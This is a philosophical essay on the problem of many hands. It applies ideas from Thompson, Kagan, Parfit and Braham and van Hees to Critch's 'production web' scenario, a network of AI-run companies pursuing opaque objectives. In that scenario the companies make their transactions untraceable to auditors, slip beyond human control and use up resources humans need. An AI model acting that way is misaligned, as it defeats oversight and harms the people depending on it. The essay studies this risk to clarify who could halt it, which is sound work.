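# Why no one's job is to stop an AI-run economy: the problem of many hands and its proposed remedies

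## The scenario, the question and the kinds of responsibility

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for something that many people brought about together. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about it in 1980 with governments in mind, since dozens of officials may have a part in a single policy. Other writers have since found it in financial crises, global warming and the collapse of companies. It also bears on a family of AI risk scenarios in which a network of AI-run companies, rather than a single rogue machine, slowly harms people and no official, executive or shareholder stops it. Whose job would it be to stop such a network, and could that person do it?

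### The production web

The usual version of the scenario comes from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley. In his *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), tech companies sell "management assistant" software that reads a firm's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly. Firms that hold back lose ground, so nearly every industry adopts it, sometimes for jobs as senior as chief executive. The result is many automated companies, meaning companies in which AI systems make most operating and management decisions.

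These companies close deals faster than human-run ones, and a group of them in materials, real estate, construction and utilities begins to trade mostly with each other. Robot factories that can build almost anything join in. Critch calls the group a production web because it can keep trading and producing without input from outside companies. Most human workers leave with generous retirement packages, and goods become very cheap. The companies then replace banks, which are slow, with digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Each company is roughly trying to maximise production in its sector, but its true objective is a large and opaque network of parameters. Eventually the web uses up things that people need and machines do not (farmland, drinking water, oxygen), and humanity dies out.

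Critch tells several versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves to keep their customers. In a third, online trading organisations go through most of the steps in about a year. His main point is that competition to produce faster pushes the world towards the same outcome, whoever carries out each step.

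Two years later he retold it with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) sort the large-scale harms that AI could do to society into six types. They first ask whether one unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for the technology. If there is no such group, they classify the harm as "diffusion of responsibility". The other five types depend on what an identifiable group of creators expected or wanted. The production web is one of their two fictional examples of diffusion. Their real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from different companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. People stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage, but Critch and Russell doubt that this will always be possible.

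But their opening question is about who made or used the technology, not who has to stop it. A harmful system might have a single known maker and yet no one with the power to stop it, or it might have a hundred makers who all answer to one regulator that could close them down at once.

The story may be wrong as a forecast. One reader, who admired Critch's post enough to have every researcher they mentored study it, thought it assumed too much efficiency. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can revolt. This objection gives reason to doubt that the takeover would be so fast or complete. It matters less for the puzzle about responsibility, which requires only that many companies' combined activity does harm.

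### Who could have called a halt

Several people in these stories are well placed to object, but Critch mentions them only briefly. He describes "concerned and overwhelmed" board members who can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. A board can normally close its own company, but these directors have no proof that anything is wrong, and a company that slowed down on a suspicion would lose its business to competitors.

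Governments do a little more. In the version with automated banks, regulators demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how their objectives will benefit society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. The stricter countries follow or "fall behind in significance". Some citizens appeal to officials to shut the whole web down. The officials cannot find a way to do this without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive, so they do not act.

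According to Critch, the courts would not help either. American competition law relies on the consumer welfare standard, which judges companies largely by their effect on buyers, and these companies sell good things at low prices. This conclusion is probably hasty, because competition law is only one branch of law. A town whose wells had run dry, for example, would have complaints unrelated to prices.

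The 2023 version leaves out the appeal to officials and ends with a dispute. By then everyone knows that the web is harmful, and humanity has to decide "when and in what way to physically stop" it. In the best case Critch and Russell imagine, people organise a shutdown that causes decades of economic dislocation, deprivation and possibly famine. In the worst case, there is a war with the companies, or humanity perishes before it agrees on a defence.

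So while a halt would still do fairly little damage, the people who could order one do not know that they need it. By the time they know, a halt would be ruinous and they cannot agree on it. Something similar happens in ordinary organisations. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, a later article on the same problem, Thompson (2014) observes that the people who knew about a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, while those with the power may not have known about it.

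### Stopping one company and stopping all of them

Critch compares the production web to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them gets distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler soon catches up. It can be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than just one person. He thinks the same may hold for an automated economy, where shutting down individual companies "will not be enough" and might even be harder than changing the structure around all of them.

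Suppose ten automated companies operate in a dry region. Each pumps 12 units of groundwater a year, and nature replenishes 100. Together they pump 120, so the region loses 20 units a year and the household wells will eventually fail. Every company has a valid permit, a human board and human shareholders, and the region's water office issues permits one at a time.

If one company closes, the other nine pump 108 units and the region still loses 8 units a year. To stop the loss, two companies would have to close, or all ten would have to cut their pumping from 12 units to 10. This assumes that the remaining companies don't pump more. If the nine took over the closed company's customers and pumped the water needed to serve them, each would pump about 13.3 units and the total would return to 120.

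A system-wide halt means stopping or sharply cutting the activity of the whole network. In the dry region, the equivalent is an order that binds all ten companies at once and brings the total down to 100. A director has the power to close one company but not to give that order.

### Five things that people call responsibility

"Who is responsible?" can mean different things here. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer quotes in full in her chapter of Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his passengers. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he always said that the winter storms were responsible. The doctors found him responsible for his actions, meaning sane. A court then held him legally responsible, and he is still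 morally responsible for the deaths. Hart drew four senses of the word from the story. For the question of who should halt an economy, it helps to divide them slightly differently, into five.

One kind of responsibility is simply causing something, as a storm or a pump can. Placani and Broadhead (2024), in *Risk and Responsibility in Context*, give the example of Julia, who breaks a window because James pushed her into it. She caused the breakage, but nobody should blame her for it. All ten companies in the dry region are responsible for the shortage in this causal sense.

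On the usual view, blameworthiness also requires that a person knew or should have known about the outcome and had some control over it. It is hard to say how much control is needed when several people contribute. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, discuss a case in which three people, unaware of each other, each pour a substance into a lake, and any two of the doses would have poisoned it. Under a strict test of control, none of them is to blame, because the lake would have been poisoned whatever any one of them did. Van de Poel and Sand reject this conclusion and suggest that a weaker kind of control must be enough. If an AI system set the pumping rate, there may not even be a human choice to assess.

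Being answerable for something requires less than being to blame for it. A person who slaps a friend in mid-conversation owes the friend an explanation, even if the explanation turns out to be a seizure. Van de Poel and Sand conclude that a reasonable suspicion that someone was in control is enough for others to demand an account from them. A water office could fairly ask all ten boards to explain themselves before deciding whether any of them had done wrong.

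Liability is an obligation to pay, repair or take punishment. It can exist without fault, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's offence. Philosophers disagree about whether moral liability works the same way. Hart tied it to blame, while the legal scholar Tony Honoré thought that causing the harm could sometimes be enough.

Another kind is forward-looking responsibility, or the duty to act, which is an obligation to see to it that something does or does not happen. Placani and Broadhead give the example of a supermarket night manager whose job is to get the shelves stocked by morning. If a careless clerk drops all the pallets, the manager did not cause the mess, but she is still responsible for getting the shelves stocked.

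The first four kinds of responsibility can all be settled completely while the water keeps falling. Experts could trace the shortage to the pumps, the public could blame the directors, the directors could explain themselves at a hearing, and the companies could compensate every household, while the region still pumped 120 units a year. The prospect of blame or a large bill may well change what companies do beforehand, but stopping the decline requires someone whose task is to reduce the total pumped.

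### A duty needs the power to carry it out

The political theorist Robert Goodin spelled out what "seeing to it" involves. The responsible person has to satisfy herself that some process is under way that will bring about the result, check from time to time that it is still working, and change or replace it when it is not. Van de Poel and Sand build on his account to set two conditions for placing such a duty on someone. She must know of at least one feasible process that leads to the result, and she must be able to monitor that process and intervene in it so that the result follows under normal circumstances. She need not be able to guarantee the result. For example, the director of a bus company is responsible for the safety of the passengers even though she cannot prevent every storm or terrorist attack.

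Their example of someone who fails the test is a resident worried about traffic in her neighbourhood. She knows that speed bumps, lights or a lower speed limit would help, but she cannot order any of them. The city council is responsible for safe streets, and it would be unreasonable to tell her that she is.

The same test applies to the ten companies. A director can monitor and stop her own pumps, so she can have a duty about her 12 units, but she cannot ensure that the region pumps no more than 100. An official could have a duty to ensure this if he had a meter on every well and the authority to halt, meaning a recognised power to order a stop and be obeyed. In Critch's story, the officials do not meet the first condition, because they know of no feasible way to shut the web down. By the time the citizens come to them, it is doubtful whether they have a duty to shut it down.

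If a duty requires power, people without power have no duty, and if nobody has the duty, nobody has much reason to acquire the power. Van de Poel and Sand offer a partial solution. A person may take on responsibility for something she does not yet control if she can reasonably expect to gain control of it. The worried resident can organise her neighbours or run for the council. They think this is usually admirable but not required. It can become required when the danger is serious and urgent, when the person has or could acquire unique capabilities to deal with it, or when she already has some connection to the problem, for example because it falls within her authority. An official who watched a production web take shape would seem to meet at least the first and last of these conditions, well before a shutdown meant civil war.

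Critch and Russell see part of this need. They call for one or more institutions to oversee the worldwide "algorithmic economy" and assess whether humanity can still shut it down or redirect it. That assessment would be useful, but they do not say who would have the job of ordering a shutdown.

### The problem of many hands

The term "problem of many hands" goes back to Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any one official because many officials contribute in many ways to a modern state's decisions. He rejected the common replies that the person at the top is responsible or that everyone is responsible collectively, because he thought both distorted the idea of moral responsibility. He preferred to ask what each official had caused and willed, and which of their excuses held up. In a 2014 article, he added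 the practical worry that if no one is responsible, or everyone is, no one is likely to do anything.

Ibo van de Poel and co-authors define the problem of many hands more strictly, as a situation in which one can reasonably hold a group morally responsible for an outcome but not any individual in it. On Thompson's version, a careful inquiry may still find particular people who made particular mistakes, though even he expects the harm to exceed the sum of what they did. On the stricter version, an inquiry would find no individual whom one could reasonably hold responsible. This version also assumes that the group can fairly be held responsible, which is far from obvious for ten competitors who may never have met.

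*Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* reports that Van de Poel and Sjoerd Zwart also separate two varieties of the problem. The backward-looking variety arises when something has gone wrong and nobody can tell who is responsible. The forward-looking variety arises when a group needs to act together to get something done. The dry region already has the forward-looking variety. No household well has failed yet, so there is nothing to blame on anyone, but somebody ought to be bringing 120 down to 100. The staff of the water office, who seem the natural candidates, are employed to check each permit application on its own merits, and a clerk who does that ten times without a mistake has done everything her employer asks.

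## Why each company's share looks too small to matter

A director who looks only at her own company is in much the same position as the clerk who looks at one permit. In the dry region, the other nine companies pump 108 units, more than the 100 that nature replaces, so the aquifer will keep falling even if she closes her pumps. The same is true for each of the other directors.

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when its causes are more than enough to produce it. Ten companies pump from the aquifer, and nine would be enough to overdraw it. So no company is pivotal, meaning that no company's own choice changes whether the water level falls.

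When one company closes its pumps, the water does fall more slowly. Suppose the water stands 400 units above the level at which the household wells fail. With ten companies pumping, it falls 20 units a year and reaches that level in 20 years. With nine, it falls 8 units a year and takes 50 years. A director who closed her company's pumps would give the households another 30 years.

### When rivals take over the orders

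Those thirty years depend on the other nine companies still pumping 12 units each. If rivals can take over a closed company's orders without limit, closing a company gains nothing unless it is the last one.

In practice something usually limits them. Suppose each permit allows at most 15 units a year. Eight companies can then still pump all 120.

| Companies that stop | Total if the rest keep pumping 12 each | Total if the rest take over the orders, up to 15 each |
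|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 120 |
| 1 | 108 | 120 |
| 2 | 96 | 120 |
| 3 | 84 | 105 |
| 4 | 72 | 90 |

Now four companies must stop instead of two, and the first two to stop don't help the households at all. The problem gets worse if the water office gives the unused permits to newcomers. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) describes something similar in American cattle farming. Ranchers who lease government land tend to buy every available grazing permit and graze as many cattle as the permits allow, because a rancher who wanted fewer cattle would do better to sell the permit to someone else. The number of cattle on that land therefore depends on the number of permits and hardly at all on any one rancher's scruples.

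Critch's production web story includes the same mechanism. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he compares competitive pressure to a control loop, which keeps a system on course by correcting departures from it. He gives two explanations of how humanity dies out in his stories. In the first, many agents together destroy it, each playing a significant part and none primarily responsible. In the second, competitive pressure gradually excludes people from control. He thinks both are true, just as a chemical and a biological account of a human body can both be true, but they suggest different remedies. The first suggests making each company care more about human survival, and the second suggests reducing the pressure on all of them.

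Critch argues from stories, so his claim that the process survives the loss of any one company is a conjecture about how completely rivals would fill the gap. In the 15-unit permit example, the first company to stop delays the outcome by thirty years if its rivals have no spare capacity, and not at all if they have enough to replace its output.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

The director now has a respectable-sounding defence: if they had not done it, someone else would have. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, calls this the excuse from alternative cause. He thinks it is more common in official life than in private life because organisations can replace one person with another. The claim that someone else would have done it is therefore often true.

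He replies that if the excuse works for one person, it works for everyone. The director excuses herself on the grounds that the other nine companies would have overdrawn the aquifer without her. But the directors of those nine can say the same, so nobody would be responsible for something that ten boards did.

Thompson treats that result as absurd, as most people would, but a stubborn director could accept it. Van de Poel's strict version of the problem of many hands allows for situations in which no individual is responsible, and she could argue that this may be one. To answer her, Thompson needs a reason to think that the director helped cause the overdraft even though it would have happened without her.

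### Counting a contributor as a cause

Under the ordinary test of causation, an act is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Each of the ten companies fails this test, because the aquifer would still have fallen without that company. Thompson therefore adopts a modification from *Causation in the Law* (1959), by Hart and Honoré, under which an act also counts as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. For example, two people might each light a fire big enough to burn down the same house. Neither fire is necessary, but each would have been if the other had not been lit, so both count as causes.

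This doesn't quite fit the dry region, where no single company pumps enough to cause an overdraft. Lawyers have a more general version, the "necessary element of a sufficient set" test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed from Hart and Honoré's work in the 1980s. It works in two steps:

1. Find a set of conditions that was actually present and was enough to produce the outcome.
2. Take the act in question out of the set. If what remains is no longer enough, the act was a cause.

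Any nine companies that include the director's pump 108 units together, which is enough to overdraw the aquifer. Without hers, the other eight pump 96, which is not enough. Her company is therefore a cause of the overdraft, and the same reasoning applies to each of the others.

However, the test is generous enough to count very small users as causes. Suppose five farms in the region also draw one unit each. The eight companies and five farms then pump 101 units, and if any one farm stopped pumping, the total would fall to exactly the 100 that nature replaces. Each farm is therefore a cause of the overdraft in the same sense as a company that pumps twelve times as much.

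Thompson can accept this because he uses causation only as a threshold. How responsible someone is depends on whether she could have done otherwise, and ignorance and compulsion may excuse her to some degree. He is wary of officials who say that they had no choice. They usually mean that they did not choose their options, like the captain in Aristotle who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. Their responsibility depends on which alternatives were realistically available. The director could not have saved the aquifer by herself, but she could have told the water office how much the ten companies were pumping in total, or asked it to set a common limit.

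Thompson also recommends describing the outcome more narrowly. Investigators probably won't find one person who caused all the environmental damage of the Gulf oil spill, but they may well find whoever skipped the usual precautions in drilling. In the dry region, the fall of the aquifer has ten overlapping causes, but the failure to add up the permits might have only one or two.

### The moral arithmetic of small contributions

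The director might accept that she is a cause of the overdraft and still ask what good her stopping would do. Derek Parfit addressed this kind of question in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The mistakes are giving each contributor an equal share of the joint result, overlooking what a set of acts does together, and dismissing small chances, small effects and unnoticeable effects. Parfit thought at the time that an act that harms nobody by itself could still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

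That would settle the director's case, but Parfit took it back. In a rough 1988 draft, *What We Together Do*, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together. The draft defends act consequentialism, which judges an act by comparing its results with those of the alternatives. If that view is right, the argument against pumping must rest on the expected effects of each company's own pumping.

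Equal shares also fail to measure the difference each person makes, although they may be a fair way to divide a bill. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, gives the example of five people who save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough. An equal share credits each person with five lives. That would justify the fifth person in joining the rescue instead of saving a stranger, who then dies, even though the fifth person's help saved nobody.

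Kagan's own answer starts with a case where the excuse looks strongest. In it, thousands of factories have smokestacks so tall that nobody breathes in more than one molecule of poison from any one of them. Together they make many people ill, but each owner says that one molecule more or less doesn't affect anyone's health. Kagan suspects that in many cases like this, most contributions do nothing, while a few trigger great harm.

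Kagan's main example is a butcher who orders a new crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Of every 25 purchases, 24 change nothing and one causes 25 more chickens to suffer. A customer who cannot tell which purchase is hers has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, so the expected harm is one chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher had ordered a replacement for hers. More generally, suppose *n* people act, one of them unknowingly triggers a total harm *H*, and together they gain a total benefit *G*. Each act then has an expected harm of *H/n* and a benefit of *G/n*. If *H* is greater than *G*, each act does more harm than good on average, so Kagan concludes that nobody should do it.

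The same calculation applies to the dry region. Suppose that losing the wells would cost the households $100 million, that each company earns $2 million from pumping, and that rivals do not take over each other's orders. Suppose also, for simplicity, that only whether the wells eventually fail matters. The director's choice then decides the outcome only if exactly one of the other nine companies stops pumping. If she has no idea how many will stop, she might treat every number from zero to nine as equally likely, which gives her a one in ten chance of deciding the outcome. The expected cost of her pumping to the households is then $10 million, five times what her company earns from it.

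Budolfson objects that people usually do have some idea how close they are to the point at which something changes. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month, so a buyer who applied Kagan's reasoning would expect to cause about one extra shirt. But anyone who knows Richard's sales knows that the chance of being buyer number 18,001 is practically zero. Budolfson argues that the number of people involved matters less than the distance between what they normally do and the point at which something changes. He thinks real supply chains for meat have enough slack at each stage to absorb one customer's choice, much as one vote is almost certain not to decide an election in which one candidate has a clear lead.

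How much this matters for the director depends on how likely her rivals are to stop. If each rival has a 1% chance of stopping, independently of the others, the chance that exactly one of them stops is about 8%. The expected cost of her pumping is then about $8 million, and Kagan's verdict still holds. If each rival's chance is 0.1%, the expected cost drops to about $0.9 million, which is less than her profit, so by the same reasoning she should keep pumping.

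If the same 120 units are divided among a hundred companies, seventeen would have to stop, so any one company is pivotal only if exactly 16 of the other 99 stop. If each company independently has a 1% chance of stopping, the probability of that is about one in 200 trillion. It would be one in a hundred if every number from 0 to 99 were equally likely. If a drought or a scandal might lead many companies to stop at once, each company's chance of being pivotal is far higher than one in 200 trillion.

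So Budolfson seems right that Kagan's shortcut is not generally valid, though it does not seem to fail in every case. He also points out an awkward consequence of his objection. It implies that producers could make buying from them blameless by deliberately adding waste to their supply chains until no single purchase made a difference. Automated companies with plenty of spare capacity might have the same effect without anyone intending it.

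The philosopher Julia Nefsky doubts Kagan's claim that all these cases, properly understood, contain triggers. He includes one he finds difficult, in which a thousand people each control a switch that adds an unnoticeable amount of current to a torture machine. Nefsky argues that where there is no precise fact about when an outcome becomes harmful, there may be no single act that makes it so. A household well does have a trigger, since the water either reaches the pump or does not. But if people are gradually excluded from control, as in Critch's description of the production web, there may be no single contract after which humanity is no longer in charge.

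### What this means for someone who fails to call a halt

Directors who pump water are doing something harmful, but many of the people who might stop a production web, such as officials, do none of the producing. Hormio's *Collective responsibility for climate change* defines a collective harm problem broadly enough to include these people. Such a problem arises when people together cause a harm, or together fail to prevent one, and no individual's act appears to make a difference.

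For Kagan, it hardly matters whether a person caused a bad result or allowed it, because a consequentialist compares how history would have gone under each option. An official who could bind all ten companies with one order is pivotal, and if the order would do more good than harm, failing to give it is as wrong as the pumping. A citizen who might write to that official has only a small chance of changing anything, so Budolfson's objection applies to her in full. The argument therefore applies most strongly to whoever is most able to stop the harm. It may also excuse that person later on, because if a shutdown would mean civil war, as it does in one of Critch's stories, ordering one could have worse expected results than doing nothing.

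Thompson lets omissions count as causes, but this raises a difficulty that pumping doesn't, because almost everybody in the region, even the schoolteachers, failed to stop the overdraft. Thompson picks out the important causes by asking what we could have expected of each person. An oil executive may have contributed less to a disaster than the workers on the rig, and yet be one of its most important causes if he neglected his duty. We can therefore apply the causal test to a failure to halt only if we already know whose duty it was, and in the dry region nobody has assigned that duty.

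Placani (2024), in *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms*, argues that people can be responsible for a collective harm even if their own contributions make no difference to it. In one example, ten strangers in a subway car hold on to straps, and without their knowing it, each strap adds an imperceptible pull to a rope around an innocent person's neck. No one's pull is necessary or sufficient for the harm, but once they see what is happening, it seems obvious that each of them should let go if they can. Placani thinks this would be just as obvious with a billion passengers, and that the main duty of each is to stop taking part wherever they can do so without unreasonable sacrifice.

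This answers the director's excuse well, but it requires less of her than the households need. Placani draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Cripps, who counts people as members of a harmful group if they contribute more than would be safe for everyone to contribute. In the dry region, the safe level is 10 units. A company that cut its pumping from 12 units to 10 would no longer belong to the group, but the region would still lose 18 units a year. In a market, someone else may also take over the share that the company gave up.

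The example also leaves out a passenger who holds no strap but is standing next to the emergency brake. The duty to stop taking part requires nothing of her. Placani allows that people can have other duties, such as helping to organise a collective response, but ranks these below the duty not to contribute. That ranking seems backwards for an official who contributes nothing and could stop everything.

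### One company that slowed down

In November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, provided a real example of a company holding back alone. It delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, in a passage quoted in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The main aim was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had been trading on the stock market for only eleven days when Amodei announced it.

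Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities for everyone else by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). That is around 6% of the six weeks, although the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

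This estimate doesn't prove that rivals fill any gap, because it doesn't isolate that effect. In explaining why the delay achieves so little, Lifland notes that Anthropic delayed one training run and carried on with the rest of its research. The same modelling estimates a larger effect from another of Anthropic's commitments, to wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one. If Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of accelerating progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. Even a delay of two or three days has some value, and Kagan would multiply it by the value of each day when the danger is that large.

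Amodei also thinks that when one company holds back, it can lead others to do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, he says that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in it. If he is right, companies influence each other's choices, and one company's decision to stop could matter more than its share suggests. But the evidence is Amodei's own recollection about hiring, and a company gives up less by copying a popular practice than by copying a six-week delay.

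He still rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He goes further than the director's excuse by arguing that the replacement would be worse, and he does not use this argument to disclaim responsibility. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. Lifland and his colleagues would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China, resuming slowly if the talks fail.

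They disagree about whether a joint halt is possible, but neither side expects much from one company's halt. Anthropic had already argued in June that a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and could credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps but committed Anthropic to taking only one of them on its own, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Common limits on the pace of AI progress would require coordination across the industry, and he warned that companies could not legally arrange some of that coordination without the government's help.

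## Group decisions for which no member is responsible

Companies that want to hold back together must decide as a group, and even a single company decides through a board. A group can follow sensible rules and still reach a decision for which no member seems responsible.

Suppose one of the ten companies in the dry region has three directors, Ana, Bruno and Carla. Its rules require it to stop pumping if the harm to the households is real, the company contributes to it, and stopping would help. The directors judge each condition separately.

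| | Is the harm real? | Does the company contribute? | Would stopping help? | Should it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bruno | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The board affirms each of the three grounds for a halt by two votes to one. But a halt requires all three grounds and each director rejects a different one, so all three directors vote against halting, and none of them has reasoned badly. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If the board decides by voting directly on the halt, the pumps keep running even though the minutes show that the board accepted every reason to stop them. If it decides by its votes on the three grounds, the company stops although no director wanted it to.

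Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, retell the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of three workers who must choose whether to give up some pay for a safety device. They vote separately on whether the danger is serious, whether the device works and whether the loss of pay is bearable, and the majority answers decide the outcome. Each question gets a majority of yes votes, so the pay cut goes through, though all three workers oppose it. When the spouses of the poorer workers complain, each worker can truthfully reply that he was against it. Pettit concludes that the spouses can blame only the group as a whole, which assumes that a group can be blamed. Such an outcome, for which no member is individually responsible, is called a responsibility void.

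A void of this kind could also keep the company pumping. Suppose its rules require it to continue if its permit covers the water, the households can get water elsewhere, and rivals would take over its orders, and to stop otherwise. Each of the three directors rejects a different one of these claims, so each thinks the company should stop. But the board accepts each claim by two votes to one, so the company keeps pumping against the judgement of every director.

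### Whether the directors could have voted differently

Braham and van Hees think Pettit draws his conclusion too quickly. On their account, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if she acted autonomously, her act was a cause of the outcome, and she had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. For causation they use the "necessary element of a sufficient set" test, the same test by which every company counted as a cause of the overdraft. To judge whether she had that opportunity, they compare how likely each of her options was to keep her from being a cause.

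A director who answers no to all three questions can never be a cause of the decision to carry on. Ana, Bruno and Carla each answered yes to two of them, so each had a safer option. All three are therefore responsible, provided that a director may reasonably give answers she does not believe. If that is unreasonable, none of them had an acceptable alternative, and Pettit is right that no member is responsible.

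Braham and van Hees developed this reply in a 2011 article, arguing that voids are unlikely in committees. In *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), they look back on that article and call Pettit's case a normative void, because it arises only if a moral rule forbids insincere voting. They also describe epistemic voids, in which everyone justifiably but falsely believes that what then happens could not happen. If each director had good grounds to be certain that the other two would stop the company anyway, her own answers would have seemed to make no difference.

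This reply is weaker for a board deciding on a halt. The board's questions are factual, and Braham and van Hees themselves are more reluctant to accept insincere votes on questions of fact, especially from people chosen for their expertise. A director who denies that the permit covers the water, when she believes that it does, is putting a falsehood in the company's records. It would be more honest to wait until the totals are read out, see what result they lead to, and ask for a vote on that result. Pettit's workers escape blame partly because they could not foresee the effect of their procedure. The directors lose that excuse once they know the result and can still reopen the question.

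Braham and van Hees concede that responsibility voids are harder to dismiss outside committees. In their example, two friends agree to meet but forget to settle where. One goes to Grand Central Station and the other to Café Central. Neither had an option that made missing each other less likely, so neither is responsible for it. Ten companies that were each willing to stop on the same day as the others, but had no way to agree on the day, would be in a similar position.

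In their 2022 reply, Duijf and Van De Putte granted that members may vote however they like and asked whether voids can still arise. They studied groups of at least three people who vote on several yes-or-no criteria, and a fixed rule then turns the group's answers into a decision. They assumed that each member knows the rule but has no idea how the others will vote, and that she is not responsible for a result if she did the most she could to avoid it. Under these assumptions the ordinary discursive dilemma never produces a void, as Braham and van Hees had said, but some other procedures do.

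In one of their examples, three experts advise a government on a farm policy. They vote on whether it will create serious inequality among farmers, whether it will produce a surplus of food, and whether society needs a surplus. The government should adopt the policy if there is no inequality and the other two answers match, because a surplus is good only if society needs one. Suppose none of the experts expects inequality. The first expects a surplus that society needs, the second expects no surplus and no need for one, and the third expects a surplus that nobody needs. The majorities are then "surplus" and "no need", so the policy is rejected. No expert could have avoided this by voting more safely, because a vote for "surplus" helps the policy if the others see a need and hurts it if they don't.

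Duijf and Van De Putte prove that a procedure has no such voids if a yes on each criterion always counts in the same direction. The board's rule for stopping the pumps meets this condition, since a yes to any of its questions can only favour a halt. A rule for approving a pumping limit might not meet it, because a tight limit may be right for a dry year and a loose one for a wet year. Finding that a proposed limit is tight would then count for or against it depending on the forecast.

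### Avoiding voids without a dictator

Braham and van Hees's 2018 article gives a general result on whether a group can rule out voids. A decision procedure is complete if it never leaves a void, and uniform if everyone who is responsible for some feature of the outcome is responsible for exactly the same features. It is dictatorial if one member can bring about any possible outcome, whatever the others do. They prove that, with three or more possible outcomes, a procedure that is both complete and uniform is dictatorial.

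Uniformity excludes cases like the following. Suppose a board can carry on as before, cut the company's pumping or close the company. One director votes to cut, another votes to close, and the chair votes to carry on and then breaks the tie in favour of her own choice. The director who voted to cut is responsible for the company's staying open, because he could have voted to close it, but he is not responsible for the failure to cut. The director who voted to close did all she could to close the company, so she is responsible only for the failure to cut, which she could have voted for. Only the chair is responsible for both. Braham and van Hees call this fragmentation of responsibility, and their example is a hiring committee with the same pattern of votes. By their account, people in Florida and New Hampshire who voted for Ralph Nader in the American presidential election of 2000 were responsible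 for George W. Bush's victory, which most of them did not want, because they could have voted for Al Gore.

The proof works by shrinking a group until one person is left:

1. Take the smallest set of members who can secure some outcome *x* whatever the rest do, and suppose that it has more than one member.
2. Let one of them back another outcome, *y*, while the others in the set back *x* and everybody outside it backs *z*. Completeness and uniformity together force the result to be *x*, *y* or *z*. They also imply that whoever backs the winning outcome against everyone else could have secured it without help.
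3. The result cannot be *z*, because the set could secure *x*. It cannot be *x*, because then a smaller set could have secured it. So it is *y*, and one member can secure *y* alone.
4. A similar step shows that she can secure *x* alone as well. The smallest set therefore had only one member after all.

Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmented responsibility than a dictator or responsibility voids. Dictatorship loses what other people know and concentrates power. Voids would let culpable managers escape responsibility after disasters such as the Bhopal gas leak or the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Fragmentation has a drawback too, because people who want to avoid blame can argue endlessly about whose part of the outcome mattered most.

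The theorem shows only that some combination of votes and expectations will produce a void or fragmentation, not how often this happens. It also does not apply to a choice between two outcomes. If a board votes yes or no on halting, the directors in the majority are all responsible for the same result. But real boards can usually also cut back, delay or ask for another study.

### When someone could have decided alone

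Braham and van Hees ask whether a person could have avoided contributing. In 2009 they applied this test to an overgrazed common pasture and concluded that every herder who helped cause the damage and could reasonably have held back was responsible. A director in the dry region would likewise be responsible if she could reasonably have cut her pumping far enough to stop being a cause. She would have to go from 12 units to 4, because eight other companies together pump 96 units, and a ninth that pumps even 5 completes a set that overdraws the aquifer.

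A stricter test counts a person as responsible only if, at some point, she could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. None of the ten directors could have brought the total down to 100 alone, so no one is responsible for the shortage under this test, although all ten are under the other. The stricter test is better suited to the question of who should have stopped the pumping, because it comes close to van de Poel and Sand's conditions for having a duty, which no single director meets either.

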